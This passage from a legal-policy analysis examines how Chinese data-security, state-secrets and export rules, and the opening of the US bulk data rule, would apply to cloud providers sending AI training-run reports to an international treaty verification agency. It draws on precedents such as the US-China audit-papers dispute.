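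State secrets fall under a separate law, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose latest revision took effect in May 2024. They can concern defence, the economy, or science and technology, and officials classify them by a formal procedure. A cloud company could hold some if a defence institute trained a model on the company's machines. Under Article 53 of the Data Security Law, the secrets law governs such data, so the export procedure for important data would not cover it. The revised secrets law also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some damage if they leaked.

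### How data become important

Article 21 makes a national coordination body, the ministries and the regions responsible for listing important data. In Shanghai, for example, city regulators have companies in their sectors classify their data. The regulators then compile a catalogue from the results and file it with the national body, under the Shanghai Municipal Government's *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the catalogues "spotty" and finds them scattered across zone lists, sector rules and technical standards. Regulators also sometimes designate data as important case by case.

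The closest thing to a general test is a national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect on 1 October 2024, according to Linklaters' *China* (2024). Companies do not have to follow it, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the export reviews, refers them to the standard's Appendix G. The appendix lists 18 factors, and one can be enough to make data important. CISTEC, a Japanese body that studies export controls, translated the factors in *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024).

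Several factors could apply to a training-run report:

- data about China's scientific and technological strength or international competitiveness
- the configuration, hardware and supply chain of critical information infrastructure
- lists of sensitive customers, such as government and defence bodies, and undisclosed purchases
- unpublished statistics on key parts of the economy, and the trade secrets of key companies
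- other data that could affect security in fields including artificial intelligence

Under the standard, classification also depends on how serious the harm would be. Data that could directly cause even ordinary harm to national security are important, and they become core data if the harm would be serious. Data that could directly harm economic operation, social order or the public interest are important only if the harm would be serious. Data that affect only one organisation or individual citizens are normally classed as general data.

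Under the CAC's 2024 rules on cross-border data flows, a company needs a security assessment to export important data only if a ministry or region has notified it that the data are important or has publicly designated them as important. The CAC repeated this in spring 2025, in answers to questions that Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* translates. It added that only 44 of the 298 export assessments it had completed by March 2025 involved declared important data.

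In further answers published in May 2025, the CAC said it would not penalise a company for never having identified or filed important data if its sector has no standard or filing rules and no regulator has told it to identify such data, according to Zhou, Gao and Zhao (2026), in *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data*. A company that receives a notice and needs to continue exporting has two months to apply for an assessment. After new risk-assessment rules came out in June 2026, the law firm CMS still wrote in *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) that a company's status "largely depends on official notifications".

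Telecoms is one of the sectors with published standards, so the Beijing provider could not use the May answers to excuse never having checked. It could still argue that its report needs no assessment until a regulator confirms that the data are important. A regulator might reply that publishing the telecoms standard had already designated everything in it. No court seems to have ruled on this, but the provider has the better argument. Under Article 29 of the Network Data Security Regulations, companies first identify and file their data, and regulators then notify them or publish the result after confirming it. The provider's argument would be much weaker if it had never filed anything, since no regulator would have had a chance to confirm the data.

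### What the catalogues cover on computing

The most relevant catalogue is the telecoms regulator's *电信领域重要数据识别指南*, a guideline for identifying important data in telecommunications. The regulator is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The guideline applies to companies with a telecoms licence, including data-centre operators, and Chinese cloud companies need the same type of licence as those operators. The 2024 edition is in force and replaced one written for basic telecoms operators, according to ChineseStandard.net's *YD/T 3867-2024 English PDF*.

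Most entries in the draft sent to the ministry for approval concern "key network facilities and information systems". These include any data centre or cloud platform with at least 10,000 server racks or 500 petabytes of storage.

| Important data in the telecoms draft | Part of the sample report it might cover |
|---|---|
| Performance parameters of key facilities | Chip model; size of the run, if one customer uses the whole site |
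| Purchases of important equipment, software and IT services for key facilities | Chip model |
| Resource data, operating information and monitoring analysis for key facilities | Size and dates |
| Data showing how well key facilities protect their networks and data | Security practices |
| Major security incidents, and undisclosed high-risk vulnerabilities that could cause them | Security incidents |
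| Unpublished statistics on industry trends or the overall state of core business | A year's pool of reports |
| Personal information on 1 million people, or on 100,000 who share certain characteristics | The register of 2 million accounts |

The draft covers cloud platforms, but it has no separate entry for computing capacity, data-centre addresses or AI training. The closest entries for capacity are "performance parameters" and "resource data", and the closest for location is "detailed" infrastructure data on the rooms that house key facilities. The sample report has no field for the data centre's address, though an agency would need the address to inspect the site.

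MIIT's industrial guideline, YD/T 4981-2024, covers 20 industries, including electronics and software and IT services. Zhou and colleagues list AI security, export-controlled technology and industrial competitiveness among its criteria, but nothing specific to computing capacity. The guideline also covers unclassified source material used to produce classified material. It may matter more to a cloud customer that makes chips or cars than to the cloud provider.

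The AI training data chapter of Beijing's export list classifies as important any "high-value sensitive data" from research and development that bears on the industry's competitiveness, such as algorithm source code, foundation-model data and test data. It also covers text, images and audio whose leak could endanger national security or the public. The chapter applies to AI companies that export training data, so it does not fit a cloud company's record of how long a customer used its chips. If the provider described the customer's model in the "training practices" field, the report would be closer to the kind of data the chapter covers.

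*千山叠璋，百川赴海* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city's first list, from August 2024, covered five fields and included a chapter on AI training data. The current list covers nine fields and keeps that chapter, but still has no entry on computing capacity.

Despite that silence, the report may still face export restrictions. In a free-trade zone with such a list, companies can export data outside the list without a security assessment, standard contract or certification. But Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* notes that companies must meet conditions to use this exemption, such as working in particular sectors. Ten provincial-level zones have issued lists, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai expands application of negative list for outbound data transfers* (2026) reports that Shanghai extended its list to the whole city in April 2026. A cloud company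 whose business appears in none of the chapters cannot safely claim the exemption and must follow the national rules.

### Applying the rules to one report

The size and dates of a single run are normally general data, because they affect little beyond the customer. But anyone who also knows the chip model can estimate how many chips the customer used. If a run of 10²⁴ operations took 30 days on chips as fast as an H100, running at half their peak speed, the customer used about 780 chips. That reveals little about a site with 20,000 chips. If one customer rented an entire site above the guideline's size limits, the same calculation would reveal the site's capacity, which looks very much like a performance parameter.

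Those limits are poorly suited to AI. A rack can hold four servers with eight chips each, so 1,000 racks could hold 32,000 chips. If these were as fast as H100s, they could complete 10²⁴ operations in under 18 hours at half capacity. Yet the site would have only a tenth of the number of racks set by the telecoms draft. It might still qualify because of its storage, because the ministry designates it, or because its operator is worth at least 10 billion yuan and its network has a high enough security grade.

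The chip model can be sensitive. Appendix G includes data that others could use to impose discriminatory bans on China, and mentions the deployment, use and repair of "special equipment". The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a report that a Beijing customer was training on restricted American chips could help the Commerce Department trace the supplier. If the chips were Chinese, the report would show how well domestic products were replacing American ones. But cloud companies often advertise the chips they rent out, and a model name from a public price list is hard to describe as important data.

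The security fields match the telecoms draft most clearly. A provider's description of how a large site protects its network would fall under the entry on security capability. A statement that the customer encrypts its weights and gives two employees access to them probably would not, since it concerns only the customer. The incident field requires four years of events, and the draft's wording would cover a major incident at a large site even if the provider had repaired the damage long ago.

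The customer's identity can change all these answers. A report on a game studio and one on a missile designer might contain the same figures, but the second could reveal a state secret or add to a list of sensitive defence customers. The provider would have to screen for such customers first.

Four hundred reports name 2,000 people, far below the telecoms draft's limits. But a register of 2 million accounts could easily contain personal information on more than a million people, which would make it important data regardless of what it showed about computing.

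### A year's reports together

A collection of reports may be important data even if each report is harmless on its own. The telecoms draft includes data produced by combining and analysing other data in its definition of important data. Much like that draft, the trade and logistics chapter of Beijing's list restricts customs data on key companies in fields such as chip-making and AI once a logistics company handles a quarter of a key company's import and export records, or more than 1,000 of its shipments, in a year. One customs form for a crate of chips is below that limit, but a year's forms could show how fast the company was building.

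The national total is already public. The China Communications Standards Association reported in a newsletter (CCSA, 2025) that China had 10.85 million standard racks and 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity, or 788 billion billion operations per second. That capacity equals roughly 800,000 H100s, if the exaflops figure and the H100's rated speed use the same numerical precision. An agency that added up its reports and got the same total would learn nothing secret.

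The agency probably could not work out China's national computing capacity from the reports anyway. If 400 runs each reached the 10²⁴ ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, they would total 4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is only about 3 per cent of the 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations that the computers in the published figure could perform in a year at half capacity. To measure national capacity, the agency would need reports of much larger runs, a far lower threshold, or a list of data centres.

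The breakdown is more sensitive than the total. The pool would show which companies train the largest models, when they start, and which chips they use, none of which China publishes. The pool would fit the factors for unpublished statistics and industrial competitiveness fairly well. It could even count as core data under the national standard if a leak could seriously harm national security, even though each report in it is general data.

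How the reports reach the agency also affects their classification. A provider that files its own reports holds only those, but a Chinese authority that collects reports from all providers holds the whole country's. Article 36 of the revised State Secrets Law requires government bodies to tighten their control of data that become state secrets when combined. The authority could therefore have to treat a collection of 400 reports as secret even if none of them was secret on its own. Sending the reports to the agency one at a time would not remove the concern, because the agency could combine them abroad.

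### What a regulator could still designate

Under the published rules, the provider could treat a basic report on an ordinary customer at a small site as general data, except for the personal fields. That might change as soon as an international agency asked for the report. A customer's chip count is a billing record before then, but a regulator could reasonably see it as intelligence about a strategic industry once it is due to go to a body whose council includes the United States.

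A regulator could notify the provider that a type of report was important data without needing a new law, and the AI security factor in Appendix G is broad enough to support that decision. Yin and colleagues expect regulators to treat data on high technology with national-security relevance as important data, if not as state secrets, especially where the data concern key components or supply-chain bottlenecks. AI chips fit that description.

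If China had joined the treaty, its government would have a reason to be more careful about designating reports as important data, since a designation that blocked them could breach the treaty. Designated reports could still leave China after passing a security assessment. But the designation would give Chinese officials a lawful way to delay or withhold particular reports, and other members could find it hard to tell whether the officials were being cautious or evading the treaty. If China had not joined, a provider should expect the government to have little tolerance for sending such reports.

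The written rules may also change before any agency exists. The Ministry of Commerce's *Action Plan for Stabilizing and Optimizing Utilization of Foreign Investment* (2026) promises national standards for important-data catalogues in several sectors, including telecommunications. The standards could add an entry for computing capacity, or make clear that ordinary usage records are general data. Until then, the Beijing provider could best protect itself by filing the types of data in its reports with the telecoms regulator before the first transfer and keeping a written copy of the regulator's answer.

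## Getting permission to send a report out of China

After sorting the fields, the Beijing provider must satisfy two separate sets of rules. The first, China's export rules, sets a procedure that depends on how many people the data cover and whether any of the data count as important. The second bans giving data to foreign authorities without official approval. This ban applies even if the report complies with the export rules, and even if the data describe one company's chips and name nobody.

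### Three procedures and their thresholds

The Personal Information Protection Law gives exporters three main procedures. In a security assessment, the CAC, China's cyberspace regulator, reviews the planned transfer and can refuse it. Under the standard contract, the exporter signs terms the CAC wrote and files the signed copy with the provincial regulator within ten working days after the contract takes effect, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons* (2026). For certification, the newest of the three, an approved body checks how the parties handle the data. The certification rules came into force on 1 January 2026.

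The CAC set the thresholds in provisions issued on 22 March 2024. Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* prints them in Chinese and English. The count restarts every 1 January and includes each person only once.

| What one provider exports in a calendar year | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Data that are neither personal nor important | None |
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None |
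| Personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people, none of it sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Personal information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Any personal information or important data held by an operator of critical information infrastructure | Security assessment |

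The last row could apply to the largest cloud companies. Critical information infrastructure means networks and systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public, and regulators notify the companies that run it. A notified provider would normally need an assessment before sending the agency even one engineer's email address.

A company that needs none of the three procedures must still tell people that it is exporting their data, obtain their separate consent where the law requires it, and assess the risks to them. The exemptions also do not cover important data. Liu Jinrui, a researcher at the China Law Society, argued in a 2024 article that the exemptions lift only the controls that protect individuals' rights.

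In January 2026, the CAC clarified that a company using the contract or certification must apply for an assessment once its exports for the year pass 1 million people, or 10,000 for sensitive data. The assessment includes the data already sent that way, and later transfers must follow the result, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026). A company that volunteers for an assessment it did not need is also bound by the result, as Mondaq's *New Regulations on Personal Information Collection and Use by Internet Applications* explains. A cautious provider might want official approval for a politically awkward transfer, but if it applied and the CAC refused, it could no longer go ahead under a contract.

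The CAC answered three more questions in July. According to MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026), the CAC has largely finished building its system and now wants to make it predictable.

### Running the two volumes through the thresholds

The 400 reports name 2,000 people. Even if one company filed all of them, the total would be far below the 100,000-person threshold, so an ordinary provider whose reports contain no sensitive or important data would need none of the three procedures.

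The payment field can change that, because an individual's bank account number is sensitive and the exemption for small volumes excludes sensitive information. If one customer out of 400 pays from her own bank account and the provider reports the account number, the provider needs a standard contract or certification for that information. Regulators have enforced this rule against companies with much more ordinary data. Conventus Law describes a case in which the regulator found that a property-management company had broken the law by sending users' accommodation records abroad, including financial account details, without using any of the three procedures.

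The payment problem affects only individuals, sole traders and perhaps employees who use their own cards. Login records could raise a similar problem, because the law also treats a person's whereabouts as sensitive, and a regulator could argue that months of IP addresses show roughly where an engineer was.

An exporter that sent the whole register of 2 million accounts, most of which name at least one person, would need an assessment. But the thresholds apply to each exporter separately. If 25 providers each held 80,000 accounts with one person per account, none would reach 100,000 people, and all 25 could send their shares without any procedure if they left out payment details. If the register included personal bank account numbers, any provider sending them for 10,000 customers would need an assessment.

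The CAC would be unlikely to let the whole register leave China in 25 pieces. The whole register would be important data under the telecoms draft, and the ministry could notify the providers that their shares were important data too.

Some exemptions apply whatever the volume of data, but none fits a report to the agency well. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025), the CAC gave further guidance on them in October 2025. One covers exports needed for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking, but a customer can rent chips without the agency knowing, so the report isn't needed for the contract. Another covers emergencies that threaten people's lives, health or property. The treaty's supporters might invoke it for a banned training run already under way, since they think such a run could endanger everyone,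 but a provider would be taking a risk if it relied on that argument without asking the CAC.

### The security assessment

The provider first assesses the risks itself. Under *数据出境安全评估办法*, the CAC's 2022 measures on the procedure, it has to examine whether the export is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data are, what harm exporting them could do, and whether the recipient can keep its promises to protect them. It then applies through the provincial regulator and attaches its assessment and the contract or other binding document it plans to sign with the recipient. A treaty or an agreement under it might serve as that document.

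The provincial office has five working days to check that the file is complete, and the CAC has seven more to decide whether to accept it. The review should then take no more than 45 working days, although the CAC can extend it for complicated cases or missing documents. Without an extension, the whole process takes up to 57 working days, or just over eleven weeks. A provider that disagrees with the result can ask for a second review within 15 working days, and the second decision is final.

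The CAC consults the provincial regulator, specialist institutions and the relevant ministries, which for computing records would presumably include the industry ministry. The reviewers assess whether the export could harm national security, the public interest, or the rights of people and organisations. They also consider the data-protection law and network security of the recipient's country. An international agency doesn't belong to a single country, so the reviewers would have to look at its host state, its own rules, or its member governments. If they chose the members, they would focus mostly on the United States' seat on the executive council.

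In its April 2025 answers, which Geopolitechs translated, the CAC said it judges whether an export of personal information is necessary by looking at the activity, the number of people affected and each item of data. For the 400 reports, the provider could argue that identifying the owner of a very large training run is the purpose of the treaty. It would have more trouble explaining why the agency needs the engineer's telephone number, and much more trouble explaining why it needs the register.

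An approval lasts three years, and the provider can apply to extend it for another three if it does so at least 60 working days before it expires. One assessment can cover multiple reports, so the provider would not have to wait twelve weeks each time. It would need a new assessment if the agency changed what it did with the data or asked for extra fields.

Published approval rates are fairly high. Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC approved more than 90 per cent of data exports in 2024, and that most of the companies that failed had not obtained the necessary consent. The approval rate was somewhat lower for important data. By March 2025 the CAC had assessed 44 projects involving such data and refused seven, or 15.9 per cent. The companies had asked to export 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325, or 63.9 per cent. Officials evidently judge each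 item separately, so a provider might get permission to report the size of a run but not security incidents.

These rates are weak evidence of the agency's chances because they come mostly from companies that wanted to move data for ordinary business, such as to a foreign parent or supplier. A request to send a foreign-run inspectorate a description of China's largest AI projects would be very different.

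### Contracts, certification and consent

The agency might refuse to sign the standard contract, even though it looks like the easier route. Its terms are fixed, and the parties may add only clauses that do not conflict with them. The recipient has to accept supervision by the Chinese regulator, including inspections and questions. Chinese law governs the contract, and the people named in the data can enforce parts of it. The UN's lawyers objected to the EU's contract clauses for much the same reasons and would probably dislike these too. The parties can at least choose arbitration over a Chinese court, which would help an organisation with immunity.

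Certification requires the exporter to inform the people concerned, obtain their separate consent and assess the risks to them, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). The risk assessment has to cover how foreign laws and policies could affect the data. For a report sent to the agency, that would mean explaining what happens if an American or Russian official on the agency's council asks for a copy.

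Passing the data on to others is also hard. Chambers lists notice, separate consent and a binding agreement with the new recipient among the conditions. To show a Beijing engineer's name to the British government, for example, the agency might need her consent and a binding British agreement to meet Chinese standards.

Consent is as poorly suited to treaty verification in China as in Europe, but China's privacy law allows a company to process personal information without consent when this is necessary to perform a legal duty. Exporting the information requires separate consent under Article 39. Most Chinese practitioners think this requirement applies only if consent was the company's legal basis for processing the information, though that limit isn't in the article's wording. A Chinese statute requiring providers to file reports would therefore have much the same effect as the German one.

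Such a statute could also remove the need for the three procedures. Article 35 of the Network Data Security Regulations lists the conditions under which a company may export personal information. One condition is that the company truly needs to export the information to perform a statutory duty. "Statutory" almost certainly refers to Chinese law, so a demand under American law would not count.

China could make a smaller change for cloud companies by issuing guidance for their sector. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, regulators did this for finance in 2025, with guidelines that let banks and other financial institutions send certain client data abroad in listed situations without going through any of the three procedures. But the regulators gave the text only to the institutions. Other treaty members would want to see the equivalent for compute providers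 before relying on it.

### The ban on giving data to foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law are nearly identical, except that Article 41 covers only personal information. Under both, the competent Chinese authorities handle foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies' requests for data, either under Chinese law and China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Without those authorities' approval, no one in China may give such bodies data stored there.

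The ban covers any amount of data, whether or not it crosses a border. Letting agency staff read reports on a terminal in the provider's Beijing office, as planned, may not be an export, but it could easily count as giving them the data. In serious cases, a company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan and may lose its business licence. According to Chambers, the maximum fine for serious breaches of the privacy law is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

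On the wording alone, the agency is probably not a "foreign judicial or law-enforcement body". "Foreign" ordinarily describes another state, whereas China would be one of the agency's founders and would sit on its council. The 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance, which contains a similar ban, has a separate clause that applies its rules to international organisations by analogy. The data-security and privacy laws have no such clause, which suggests that legislators did not mean their bans to cover these organisations. An agency that only checked reports and told its members what it found would also not be enforcing law against anyone in China.

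A Chinese regulator could answer each of these points. Chinese officials use *zhifa*, the term for law enforcement, for the everyday work of administrative regulators as well as the police, so it would easily cover inspectors who can demand records and trigger penalties. The regulator could equally read the 2018 clause as showing that international bodies, too, are expected to go through the government under Chinese law. The ban exists to stop foreign governments from getting evidence without Beijing's knowledge, and several foreign governments would have seats on the agency's council. If the provider could send its file to the agency and the US member could then read it, the ban would achieve little.

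The narrow reading fits the text better, but a provider would be foolish to rely on it. The provider could lose its licence if it wrongly decides that it needs no approval, whereas an unnecessary request would only take some time. The provider is in a worse position if China has not joined the treaty, because Beijing would then regard the agency as a foreign body, and the agency's requests would have no standing in Chinese law.

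A provider that wants approval may not know whom to ask, because neither article names the authority. The Ministry of Justice handles many foreign judicial requests, and the securities regulator handles requests from its foreign counterparts, but no agency is responsible for requests about AI verification.

A provider can avoid most of this by filing with a Chinese national authority. It then gives data only to its own government, and the ban applies to organisations and individuals who act without the government's approval. The authority would have its own duty under Article 36 of the privacy law (a separate provision from Article 36 of the Data Security Law), which requires state bodies to keep personal information in China and carry out a security assessment before sending it abroad, but the reviewers and the exporter would at least be parts of the same government.

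### Countermeasures and blocking rules

Under the Commerce Ministry's 2021 blocking rules, the Chinese government can also forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign laws that improperly stop them from doing business with third countries. The rules do not apply where a treaty that China has joined provides for the foreign law to apply abroad, so the agency's founders could address them in its founding treaty.

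The State Council's March 2025 provisions on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law are more of a worry. China uses that law to retaliate against foreign people and organisations that it accuses of harming its interests, and the provisions list restricting their access to data and personal information as one possible measure. The agency is an unlikely target while China is a member, but its staff are more exposed, because China has sanctioned foreign politicians, researchers and former officials, and an agency in this field might well want to hire some of them. If the agency sent one of them to Beijing as an inspector, a provider could be breaking Chinese law by showing her a report that the treaty required it to show her.

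The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, applies to overseas organisations and individuals that endanger China's cybersecurity. According to Chambers, the authorities can freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. An agency that received Chinese security descriptions and then lost them to hackers might need its legal immunities to protect it from such measures.

### What a treaty can change

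Article 38 of the privacy law lets exporters follow the conditions for sending personal information abroad that are set by a treaty or international agreement China has joined. Article 36 of the Network Data Security Regulations repeats the rule. This is the most useful provision for the agency's founders because a treaty could replace the contract, the certificate and probably the assessment with its own procedure.

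The sentence's scope is uncertain because it covers "conditions" followed by the Chinese equivalent of "etc.", which might or might not include the duties to inform people and obtain their consent. The same article still requires the exporter to ensure that the recipient protects the data to the law's standard. Operators of critical infrastructure must also, under Article 40, keep personal information in China and pass an assessment before exporting it. Article 38 lists that assessment among the conditions for export, which suggests that a treaty can replace it too, but Article 40 makes exceptions only for laws, regulations and CAC rules and doesn't mention treaties.

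A vague treaty would not be enough to get reports out of China. China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement whose members promise not to prevent data transfers that businesses need. Data exporters in China still go through the CAC's procedures when they send data to other members. The agreement also lets each government take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, and other members cannot dispute it.

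Tax reporting is a better precedent, because China has exchanged financial account information with other governments every year since 2018 under the Common Reporting Standard, the international system for finding money that people hold abroad. Chinese banks identify accounts held by residents of other countries and report names, balances and income to the tax administration, which sends them to those countries. China therefore already sends sensitive personal information abroad in bulk, without suspecting the account holders of wrongdoing, because it joined an agreement and then wrote domestic rules to carry it out. However, the information is mostly about people who live abroad and has little to do with China's technological position.

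Article 37 of the Network Data Security Regulations, which directly follows the article on treaties, contains no similar treaty provision for important data and requires such data to pass a security assessment. The difference appears deliberate. Legislators were willing to let treaties set the terms for individuals' data, but kept a case-by-case decision for data that could harm the state.

There are two partial substitutes. The first is a separate procedure for training-run reports, which China's legislature or the State Council could write because the CAC's 2022 assessment measures give way where laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. China's constitution does not say where treaties rank, so it is unclear whether the treaty itself would count as such a law once the legislature's standing committee ratified it, and a provider should not have to take that risk. The second is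 Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which covers all data and whose reference to treaties gives the authorities a basis for approving the agency's requests. That approval would lift the ban on answering foreign bodies, but it would not clearly replace the export assessment.

China has accepted a similar arrangement for its chemical industry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Chinese companies declare certain chemicals to their government, which passes the declarations to an international organisation in The Hague. The organisation's inspectors also visit Chinese plants. This is evidence that China sometimes lets an international body see sensitive industrial records. But China adopted its domestic regulations for this in 1995, before the modern data laws, so they don't show how the CAC would treat important data today.

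The agency's location might matter as well, because Chinese export rules depend mainly on whether data leave the country or someone abroad can read them. The GDPR's transfer rules, by contrast, apply to an international organisation wherever it is based. In July 2026, governments signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry weekly. Nobody has proposed sending it training-run reports, but a provider that delivered one to a server in Shanghai might not be exporting it until someone logged in from abroad, though this arrangement would be unlikely to reassure American officials.

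### The audit-papers dispute

China and the United States have already disputed whether foreign inspectors may read confidential files in China. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors abroad. The board's inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record how it checked a company's accounts. For Chinese companies, these papers can contain customer lists, bank records and correspondence with government bodies.

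In 2009, China's securities regulator and two other agencies issued rules requiring these papers to stay in China. Foreign regulators who wanted an on-site inspection had to let Chinese regulators lead it or rely on their findings. The American board wouldn't accept inspections run by others, and the Chinese side said the papers might contain state secrets. A 2013 memorandum let the board request papers for particular enforcement cases but did not provide for regular inspections. Since 2020, Article 177 of the Securities Law has also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China, and has barred people there from sending securities documents abroad without official consent.

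In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms for refusing to hand over papers. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade it. An administrative judge ordered a six-month ban on four of them in 2014, and they settled the following year for $500,000 each. A cloud company that received a demand from the agency but lacked Beijing's approval to comply would also have to choose between refusing the demand and breaking Chinese law.

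In 2020, the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, then listed on Nasdaq, admitted that it had invented much of its revenue. Congress responded that December by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The board formally found in December 2021 that China was blocking its inspections, and by August 2022 the SEC had named more than 150 companies at risk of a ban.

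On 26 August 2022 the board signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the American account, the board could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side, see papers with nothing removed, interview the staff involved, and pass what it learned to the SEC. The Chinese regulator emphasized instead that the Americans would obtain papers through the Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews. Inspectors could view papers containing some sensitive details, such as personal information, but not copy them.

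More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November 2022. They inspected KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm and reviewed four audits at each. They had enough access to find serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG's audits and three of PwC's, which the board reported in May 2023. The board had already withdrawn its finding of obstruction in December 2022, which ended the immediate threat of delisting. Two weeks later, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

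China revised its confidentiality rules to match, dropping the requirement that Chinese regulators lead inspections. Under the revised rules, in force since 31 March 2023, foreign regulators go through a cooperation mechanism and Chinese authorities assist them. China never repealed Article 177, and companies and auditors still need official consent before they cooperate. Chinese law had always allowed the government to give this consent, and the government became more willing to do so.

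Chinese data rules treat Hong Kong as outside the mainland, so bringing mainland papers there was a transfer that needed permission, but the city stayed under Beijing's ultimate authority. Agency staff could read training-run reports there on similar terms. The lighter standard contract for transfers between Hong Kong and nearby Guangdong cities wouldn't help much, because the CAC confirmed in January 2026 that sending data beyond that region requires one of the ordinary procedures, MLex reported.

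The weakness of this precedent is that companies can avoid inspection by leaving the stock exchange. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but many observers thought Beijing wanted to keep their audit papers away from American inspectors. If the operators of China's most sensitive data centres could leave a verification scheme in the same way, the scheme would miss the operators it was meant to monitor.

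The Americans also had a threat that the agency would lack. Under a law passed by Congress, Chinese companies stood to lose access to the world's largest stock market by a set date. The agency could only report a missing file to its members and hope that they acted.

Access has lasted longer than many people expected. In November 2023 the board fined auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7.9 million, and by mid-2025 it had made no new finding of obstruction. If China stops cooperating, the board can make such a finding, which would start the two-year count towards a trading ban. The arrangement also depends on the board's survival. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the attempt failed in the Senate. Had it succeeded, the Americans might have had to negotiate with Beijing again, because China had made its promises to the board.

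## Checking a report against US limits on sending data abroad

A cloud company in Texas would probably find it easier to send the sample report abroad than its counterparts in Frankfurt and Beijing would. The first law to check is the Justice Department's bulk data rule (28 CFR Part 202), which limits deals that would give certain data on Americans to six countries of concern, including China and Russia, or to covered persons tied to them. Most of the rule took effect in April 2025, and the remaining duties, mainly on audits and reporting, followed in October.

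*Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

With a few exceptions, the rule applies only if the answer to each of these four questions is yes. Are the data about US persons and in a listed category? Do they cover enough people? Would the provider hand them over through one of four types of transaction? Would a country of concern or a covered person get access?

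### Whose data the rule protects

US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone who is physically in the United States. A report on a Brazilian company with Brazilian owners and staff, all living in Brazil, would fall outside the rule. Most of the reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 would also fall outside it, because they concerned only foreign customers. The rule matters here because the sample report also covers American customers.

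Most of the prohibitions also apply only to US persons. An American cloud company's German subsidiary is a foreign person, so it could normally send an American customer's details from Frankfurt without breaching Part 202. A German branch that is not a separate legal entity counts as part of the American company, so the prohibitions apply to it.

The rule does not cover data that do not relate to an individual, even if they are trade secrets. It therefore excludes the size, dates and chip model of a company's run, although these were among the fields that caused the Beijing provider the most trouble.

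The rule has six categories of sensitive personal data. A training-run report contains no health, genetic or biometric data, but it could contain personal financial data, such as an individual's card number. It could also contain "covered personal identifiers", combinations of details that can identify someone. In the final rule, the Department of Justice (2025) explained that contact details linked only to other contact details do not count. A name with an email address is therefore not covered, but adding an IP address brings the combination into the category.

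In the sample report, the owners' names and home addresses would normally fall outside the rule, while the engineer's name, user name and IP addresses would fall inside it. A register of 2 million accounts that listed only names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses would generally fall outside too, however many Americans it covered, although European and Chinese regulators would object to it much more readily than to 400 reports. The way a seller describes such data can bring it inside the rule. One of the Department's examples is a list of home addresses described as belonging to active-duty military officers.

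The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of frequently asked questions, confirms that coded, anonymised and encrypted data still count. But a list of device addresses with nothing else attached is not a covered identifier, even if the recipient could get the users' names from unrelated companies. The US test depends on what passes between the same or related parties, whereas the EU test covers any means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. If the provider sent the agency coded logs in March and the names in June, the two sets would be linkable under the US test. It is less clear whether they would be linkable if the agency got the names from the Commerce Department, because the rule does not define "related parties".

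### The 12-month thresholds

The US limits apply to most of these data only in bulk. The provider counts the US persons whose data it has given to the same recipient in the previous 12 months. This is a rolling period, unlike China's, which restarts each January. In the table, each account in the register is assumed to belong to a different American.

| Category | Bulk threshold | 400 reports | Register of 2 million accounts |
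|---|---|---|---|
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 US persons | Below | Bulk if 5 per cent of accounts include login records |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 US persons | Below | Bulk if 0.5 per cent include an individual's card or bank account |
| Precise geolocation, to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 US devices | Probably none | Probably none |
| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons | None | None |
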